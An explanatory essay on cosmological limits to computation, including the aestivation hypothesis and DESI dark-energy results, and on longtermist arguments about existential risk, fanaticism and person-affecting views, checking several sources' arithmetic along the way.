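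### The most that the future could compute

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, put a number on the limit in 2004. They imagined self-copying machines that leave Earth at close to the speed of light, turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Energy can get back only from the nearer half of the distance to the horizon, and expansion weakens the light on its way. The total that arrives is

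E = Ω_m c^5/128GH

where Ω_m is matter's share of the universe's energy, about 0.3. They give this as 3.5×10^67 joules. At the de Sitter temperature, that is enough to process 1.35×10^120 bits.

Their energy figure is probably too low. With H at 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, the formula gives 3.7×10^67 joules, which is close to their figure. But the derivation lowers the density of matter at each distance to allow for expansion during the machines' journey, without enlarging the region that holds the matter. The matter has only spread out, so the machines would still find all of it. Correcting this multiplies the energy by 2.9. The paper says a more realistic expansion history would roughly double the result, so the limit is nearer 10^121.

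The limit also applies to energy brought back to one place. By the same formula, the matter now inside the horizon holds 64 times as much energy, and colonies that never sent results home could use it where they found it. That matters for counting lives, because emulating a life doesn't require sending results anywhere.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years. Their figure matches 399 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. Only 295 doublings remain if the count starts from the 2×10^31 operations that Lloyd estimated for all computers up to 2002. These would take about 440 years at 18 months each, or 590 years at two years each.

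Krauss and Starkman's bound is almost the same as Lloyd's 10^120 operations for the universe's past. Lloyd multiplies the energy in view, roughly c^5t/G, by t/ħ to get operations. Krauss and Starkman divide an energy of roughly c^5/GH by the energy needed to erase a bit, roughly ħH. At present 1/H is about 14 billion years, close to the age of the universe, so both calculations give roughly (cosmic time/Planck time)^2. For Krauss and Starkman the square is 6.7×10^121, and the numerical factors they keep reduce it to about 10^120. Lloyd counts changes that matter could have made already, while Krauss and Starkman count bits that a civilization would have enough energy to process in the future.

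### From 10^85 to 10^120

Bostrom's estimate allows 10^85 operations, which is smaller than 10^120 by a factor of about 10^35. Temperature accounts for most of the difference.

| Energy used | Joules | Temperature | Bit erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight, as Bostrom assumes | 2.9×10^64 | 300 K | 10^85 |
| The same starlight, saved for later | 2.9×10^64 | 2.7×10^-30 K | 1.1×10^117 |
| Matter turned into energy and sent home | 3.5×10^67 | 2.7×10^-30 K | 1.35×10^120 |

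Computing at the de Sitter temperature instead of 300 K multiplies the total by 1.1×10^32. Using more energy multiplies it by about another 1,200. Turning Bostrom's 10^20 stars completely into energy would yield about 300 times the energy he assumes from their light. Gas and dark matter supply the remaining factor of four, even after losses on the way home. At Bostrom's 10^27 operations per life, 10^120 operations would be enough for 10^93 lives.

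### Sleeping until the universe is cold

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that alien civilizations may already be waiting for the universe to cool so that they can compute more. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer version of hibernation, is an answer to the Fermi question of why we see no aliens. Early civilizations would have taken control of large regions and then gone dormant. The microwave background, the radiation left over from the big bang, will cool from about 3 K now to the de Sitter temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would now.

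The sleepers wouldn't need to put out the stars, since starlight carries away little mass. But they would have to coordinate so that no faction started computing early, and to hold their territory against rivals for over a trillion years.

In practice the gain would be much smaller than 10^30, because a computer's waste heat warms it. Sandberg and colleagues consider a computer that fills a supercluster of galaxies about 160 million light years in radius. A single watt of waste heat would keep it at 3×10^-11 K, ten billion billion times the de Sitter temperature. If it ran close to the de Sitter temperature, it could perform 10^115 erasures, but it would have to pause for 10^17 years after each one. Their "more realistic" version works at 10^-8 K and performs 10^93 erasures over 6×10^44 years. The same energy would allow about 6×10^84 erasures at today's temperature of 3 K, so waiting multiplies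 the total by about 300 million.

Even this assumes that matter lasts. If protons decay within 10^33 years, the computer has to use its energy faster and runs warmer. The paper gives 10^80 erasures for that case, but its own figures for power and temperature imply about 10^90. The larger totals depend just as much on the working temperature. At 10^-8 K, the 3.5×10^67 joules in Krauss and Starkman's calculation would allow 4×10^98 erasures, or 4×10^71 of Bostrom's lives. That is far more than 10^58 lives but a tiny fraction of 10^93.

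Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization doesn't have to wait. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to dump entropy into surroundings at a fixed temperature, such as the microwave background. A civilization could instead put the entropy into any system that isn't yet in equilibrium. Such a system has room for more entropy, and each bit of that room can take in one erased bit, whatever the temperature of the microwave background.

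For example, an engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power a machine that erases bits and push the resulting entropy into the colder body, until both reach the same temperature. If the engine is reversible, it wastes no usable energy, and no heat has to be released into the sky. The universe today is full of such temperature differences, so a civilization could compute now without reducing how much it could compute later.

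A civilization has an incentive to wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference it could exploit within that matter. It then has uniformly warm matter under a cooling sky. If it exploited each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came, it would gain almost nothing, because each step's yield is proportional to the square of the drop. If it waited for the lowest temperature, the number of bits it could erase would be inversely proportional to that temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues assumed. Even then, it could use spare matter to enclose some of the background radiation and exploit that as another body.

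So the far future may still offer a large gain, but only after a very long period of activity. This weakens aestivation as an explanation for why we see no other civilizations, since the cooling of the universe gives a civilization another reason to gather as much matter as it can early on. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether the remaining incentive would hold given the practical limits of insulation and the thinning of the background radiation.

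### If dark energy is not constant

The de Sitter temperature stays fixed only if dark energy does, and recent measurements cast doubt on that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. In March 2025, results from its first three years suggested that dark energy is weakening. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that these results, combined with the microwave background, disagree with constant dark energy at 3.1σ, a gap that would arise by chance about once in 500 tries. Some combinations that add supernovae, exploding stars that serve as distance markers, had raised the disagreement to 4.2σ.

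Later work has mostly weakened the case for changing dark energy. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines six years of data from the separate Dark Energy Survey with DESI and the microwave background. It estimates the pressure ratio w at −0.82 today, compared with −1 for constant dark energy, and the overall result is 3.0σ from constant dark energy. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) notes that reanalysed supernova data give results closer to constant dark energy. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) finds that two of the three supernova samples now give a difference of less than 3σ.

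Cosmologists are split over the DESI result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by it and George Efstathiou as confident that the team has misinterpreted it. Berkeley Lab (2026) expects DESI's full five-year survey to yield its first dark energy results in 2027.

If dark energy is weakening, it could recover, fade almost to nothing, or turn negative and pull the universe back together, according to *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026). Each outcome would change the limits on computation differently.

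If dark energy fades, endless life may be possible again. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (Freese and Kinney, 2002) showed that if w stays at any fixed value above −1, the temperature of the horizon's radiation falls in proportion to 1/t, faster than Dyson's plan requires. The 10^120 limit would then no longer hold. The alarm clocks could still fail, though Freese and Kinney argue that a growing horizon keeps opening up lower energy states, so a machine need never freeze. They call this argument speculative, and they accept that memory would stay finite as long as the expansion accelerates.

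If dark energy instead grew stronger over time, with w below −1, the horizon's radiation would get warmer. Krauss and Starkman find much tighter limits in this case, and a civilization would do best to compute early.

A civilization would have the least time to compute if the universe collapsed. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits a model with a negative cosmological constant to the DESI and Dark Energy Survey data, and in its best fit the universe ends in about 20 billion years. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds a 93.8% preference (less than 2σ) for a change to negative dark energy, which may lead to a collapse. Both forecasts depend on the model chosen, because the data cover only the past.

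A crunch in 20 billion years would cut short the 32 billion years of starlight in Bostrom's estimate, and the most distant colonists would arrive with hardly any time left. That might lower his total by a factor of ten. A patient civilization would lose far more, because the sky would take about 270 billion years to cool to 10^-8 K. Of the proposals for endless life, only Tipler's could still work, and only if the collapse supplied unlimited energy.

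## What do these numbers show about what to do now?

A total such as 10^58 lives describes only what is possible. To draw advice from it, philosophers ask how much of the total we lose by waiting and how much we would lose by dying out. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts with the cost of waiting. Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed that it has 10^13 stars. Each could power 10^42 operations per second, Bradbury's figure for a Matrioshka brain, and a human mind needs about 10^17:

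10^13 stars × 10^42 ops per second = 10^55 ops per second

10^55 ops per second ÷ 10^17 ops per second per mind = 10^38 minds at once

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means that 10^38 people who could have lived never come to exist. Bostrom gives this as about 10^29 lives per second. For readers who doubt that computers could house people, he also calculated the loss assuming 10^10 biological humans around each star, and it is still over 10^13 lives per second.

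Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. If the resources last a billion years, 1% of them is 10 million years' worth, so Bostrom values a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk more highly than avoiding a delay of 10 million years.

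Ord finds a similar trade-off from the expansion of space. The affectable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or 1% in 50 million years. A year's delay therefore loses three galaxies, but it is still worthwhile if it raises our chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. This trade-off stays the same if the universe could hold more lives, because the loss from delay and the value of survival grow in proportion. With 10^58 possible lives, a year's delay would lose 2×10^48 of them.

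Both comparisons leave out the danger of waiting. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. If that risk continues until people settle other worlds, ten years of delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, and the longest delay worth accepting for a one-point cut in risk falls from 10 million years to about ten. Safety still comes first, but settling other worlds fairly quickly might be the safest course.

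Speed matters more on a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it would cut lives short, by an average of 40 years in Bostrom's estimate. Delay is also bad, because people would die of old age before the benefits arrived. Bostrom thinks there is at least a 1% chance that some people alive today could live to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps for billions of years. Someone who holds this view must therefore balance safety against speed, while a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being whoever enjoys it, should always choose safety.

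### From possible lives to expected lives

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) turned the argument into a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Even if we count only the 10^16 lives that Earth could support, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would save an expected 10^8 lives. An expected value is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

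Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10^54 years of emulated life and equates this with 10^71 operations. But at 10^17 operations per second, 10^54 years of life takes about 3×10^78 operations, so the paper seems to have left out the number of seconds in a year. The inputs in its notes support the figure of 10^54 years.

A second calculation is also wrong. Bostrom assumes a 1% chance that the digital estimate of 10^52 hundred-year lives is correct, and supposes that someone cuts extinction risk by 10^-20. The expected gain is 10^30 lives, but the paper gives the equivalent of 10^20. The missing factor of ten billion doesn't change the conclusion, since either number exceeds anything ordinary charity could achieve. With totals this large, the important question is whether anyone can change the probability of extinction at all, and by how much.

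Bostrom made the same appeal in *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks from AI. He wrote that if one teardrop stood for all the joy in one life, the joy of 10^58 lives could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He adds, "It is really important that we make sure these truly are tears of joy." The image conveys how much we could lose to a badly designed AI, but estimating the chance of that loss requires separate evidence.

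To get from possible lives to expected ones, Newberry multiplied how long humanity might last by how many people could live at once in each of four futures, and invited readers to supply their own probabilities. For digital lives, Newberry assumed that 1% of the available sunlight or starlight powers minds that use 20 watts each, as a human brain does.

| Where humanity lives | Biological lives | Digital lives |
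|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry's overall estimate of 10^30 expected lives is oddly low compared with the figures in the table. A 1% chance of filling the affectable universe with biological people would by itself contribute 10^43 expected lives, so a total of 10^30 implies that this future has a probability of at most 10^-15. Yet Newberry calls it "unduly sceptical" to think intergalactic travel is close to impossible.

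Newberry also considers a sceptic who thinks we will never leave the Solar System, sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that we settle it, and expects a trillionth of our resources to go to digital people. Newberry calculates 10^28 expected lives on these assumptions, but the inputs printed in the report multiply to only about 10^23, which is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

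### What a hundred dollars could buy

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that the effects of our actions more than about a century from now matter most, at least when we choose careers or decide how to spend money. They use much smaller totals, with a main estimate of 10^24 future lives, and repeat every calculation with 10^18 and 10^14. For comparison, insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

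| Use of $100 | Lives saved if we expect 10^24 | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI safety ranks first in every column, but its inputs are the least well supported. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they chose as a cautious figure because the median in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. They also suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, but they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for how much such spending achieves.

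The probability we assign to the risk can matter more than whether we count lives in the distant future. If we count only the eight billion people alive today and assume a 0.1% risk, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as the same amount spent on bednets. With a 5% risk, it saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as bednets would. Someone who accepts the 5% figure and the assumption about what $1 billion achieves has a strong reason to spend on AI safety, even without counting 10^58 future lives.

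Even the asteroid figures depend heavily on their inputs. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) expect 10^14 future lives and calculate that a $20 billion asteroid defence would save a life for every $400 spent. With the same expected population, the table above gives a cost of over $3 million per life. The paper uses a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact, while the table uses a one in 150 million chance of a large impact with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The two calculations also differ on how much of the risk the spending removes. Asteroid defence is more cost-effective than bednets with the paper's inputs, but far less cost-effective with the table's.

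Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that their conclusion would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the long-term future, because the best opportunities would be gone. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is correct.

### If the danger never ends

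A reduction in risk is worth 10^58 lives, or even 10^14, only if humanity then goes on to survive for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this assumption in *High risk low reward*. Suppose that every century carries the same extinction risk, r, and that each century humanity survives has the same value, v. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n, so the expected value of the future is

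v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, the expected total value is v/r, counting this century, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. The risk r cancels out because a higher r means the same fractional cut removes more risk, but also makes the expected future shorter. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future after this century is worth four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, gains a tenth of a century, and eliminating it gains one century.

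Reducing risk now has astronomical value only if the risk later becomes very low. Supporters of existential-risk reduction often argue that this will happen, and that we live in a "time of perils" when the risk is unusually high. The table shows the value of cutting only this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, if the risk per century starts at 20% and later falls to 1 in 10,000.

| Length of the dangerous period | Gain from the cut, in centuries of value |
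|---|---|
| 1 century | 200 |
| 10 centuries | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

So the danger has to pass soon and almost completely. Thorstad thinks the evidence that it will is weak. Safety research might reduce risk faster than new technology adds to it, but a commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that one model of this relies on research cutting risk exponentially and quickly. Space settlement might also reduce the danger. Ord notes that independent settlements would make a civilization harder to destroy, but that war or ideology could spread between them while they remained in contact. A hostile AI could presumably spread too.

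Growth in the value of each century adds less to the value of reducing risk than it seems to. If every century has the same value, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains a tenth of the first century's value. If value grows in proportion to time, the gain is half of the first century's value. If it grows as the cube of time, as the volume of an expanding sphere does, the gain is 60 times the first century's value. But at a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving the 100,000 years that light takes to cross the Milky Way is about 10^-97, so expansion can produce astronomical value only if it also makes us safer.

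In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that leading models leave out important quantities and so overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing risk. One mistake is to confuse risk in a single century with risk over the whole future. Bostrom's 10^16 lives require humanity to last a billion years. We would have to keep the average risk below about two in a million per century, some 100,000 times lower than 20%, to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long. Thorstad also objects that some models ignore the dangers that remain after we deal with one, or assume that the population will grow to fill the available space.

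Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* considers another way the benefit of an action can fade. If we prevent a catastrophe, a later event could make our success irrelevant, such as another catastrophe that would have happened anyway. If such events arrive at a rate r per year, the chance that our action still matters after t years is e^(−rt). The total benefit is then proportional to 1/r if each year has the same value, and to 1/r^4 if the value of each year grows as the cube of time. With cubic growth, a rate ten times lower makes the benefit 10,000 times larger. Nobody knows the rate, so a small chance that it is extremely low can account for most of the expected value. Tarsney finds that longtermism does well if we maximize expected value, but that under some assumptions about the world, its advantage comes mainly from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

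### Tiny chances of vast rewards

Greaves and MacAskill give an example of such a payoff. One option saves a thousand lives for certain. The other has a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The second saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but if we choose it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always prefers a tiny chance of a payoff to a certain benefit once the payoff is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most likely ways for their case to fail.

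Fanaticism is harder to avoid than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas, whose 2020 argument Greaves and MacAskill summarize, consider a series of swaps. The first trades a certain benefit for a 99% chance of one twice as large, and each later swap again multiplies the chance by 0.99 and doubles the prize. Each swap seems sensible, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of getting anything is one in a trillion. Anyone who rejects that final gamble must refuse at least one of the swaps, and would have to refuse it however much larger the prize became. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

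Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to base their choices on irrelevant facts. Whether they should take a gamble today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which the gamble cannot affect. These arguments show that the alternatives to fanaticism have serious problems, but they don't make it easier to accept losing a thousand lives for a one in a trillion chance.

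The worry about fanaticism may not apply to governments. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. People wear helmets to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and we don't usually consider that fanatical. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by only one in ten billion, so the worry is stronger. It is stronger still for Bostrom's reduction of 10^-20, which no evidence could distinguish from zero.

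### Do the extra lives count?

According to *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, the usual argument assumes that creating a person who lives 50 happy years is as good as giving an existing person 50 more happy years. Many people disagree. On a person-affecting view, extinction deprives nobody of a future life, because the people who would have lived those lives never exist.

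One reply is that person-affecting views have problems too. When a policy changes who is born, nobody born under it is worse off than they would otherwise have been, so narrow versions of the view struggle to explain why we should choose the policy that gives people better lives. Thornley argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that every version fails in some case of this kind.

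Greaves and MacAskill reply more modestly that an AI that took control, or a dictator who used AI to stay in power, could shape a large population for as long as civilization lasted. Many people would exist either way, so preventing this would improve future lives, and the case for it doesn't depend on more lives being better. The argument still fails on some strict person-affecting views, because different people would be born in each case.

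Supporters must also count a distant life as much as a present one. If we discounted well-being by 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for less than 10^-43 of one today, and the argument would fail even with 10^58 lives if most of them were much further in the future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount defeats their case. Greaves and colleagues reply that if we could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, we should save the two.

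Another objection is that future lives may be bad. If they contain more suffering than happiness, surviving to create 10^58 of them would be a disaster. Bostrom answers that a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably also make lives worth living, but it might not do so. Even a pessimist who sees no reason to prevent extinction still has reason to work on improving the future.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop this idea in their 2025 essay series *Better Futures*. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and would achieve only 10% of the possible value if it did. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Ending all extinction risk would raise it to 10%, while making a surviving civilization as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. The 10% is an assumption, though MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future could be pleasant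 and still lose most of its possible value through one lasting moral mistake. How much effort improving the future justifies depends on whether anyone today can make such improvements last.

Some critics accept that longtermist projects do the most good but deny that we have a duty to support them. Greaves and colleagues think we do have this duty, because so much is at stake. They compare it to ruining your clothes in a shallow pond, which you must do to save a drowning child but need not do to fetch a child's football. Karri Heikkinen challenges this by appealing to moral views on which tiny benefits to many people should not be added together. Greaves and MacAskill respond that voting and cutting carbon emissions also give each person only a tiny expected benefit, and that we sometimes have a duty to do them.

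The most troubling objection is that such figures could excuse harm to people alive now. Bostrom concluded in 2013 that the direct benefit of saving a billion lives is almost certainly smaller than the effect, good or bad, that saving them would have on existential risk. Someone who believed this could let a billion people die, or kill them, to reduce that risk slightly. Greaves and MacAskill ask whether the French Revolution's long-term benefits would justify the guillotine. They answer no, because the prohibition on such acts is absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to get similar benefits, just as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

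The first answer is stronger, since the second holds only in most cases. But the first depends on a moral rule that isn't part of the expected-value calculation, so anyone who relies on the calculation alone lacks that protection. Greaves and MacAskill mention that medieval people who cared about the distant future might have tried to improve it by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. A rule against serious harm would have stopped them even though they couldn't have known their forecast was wrong.
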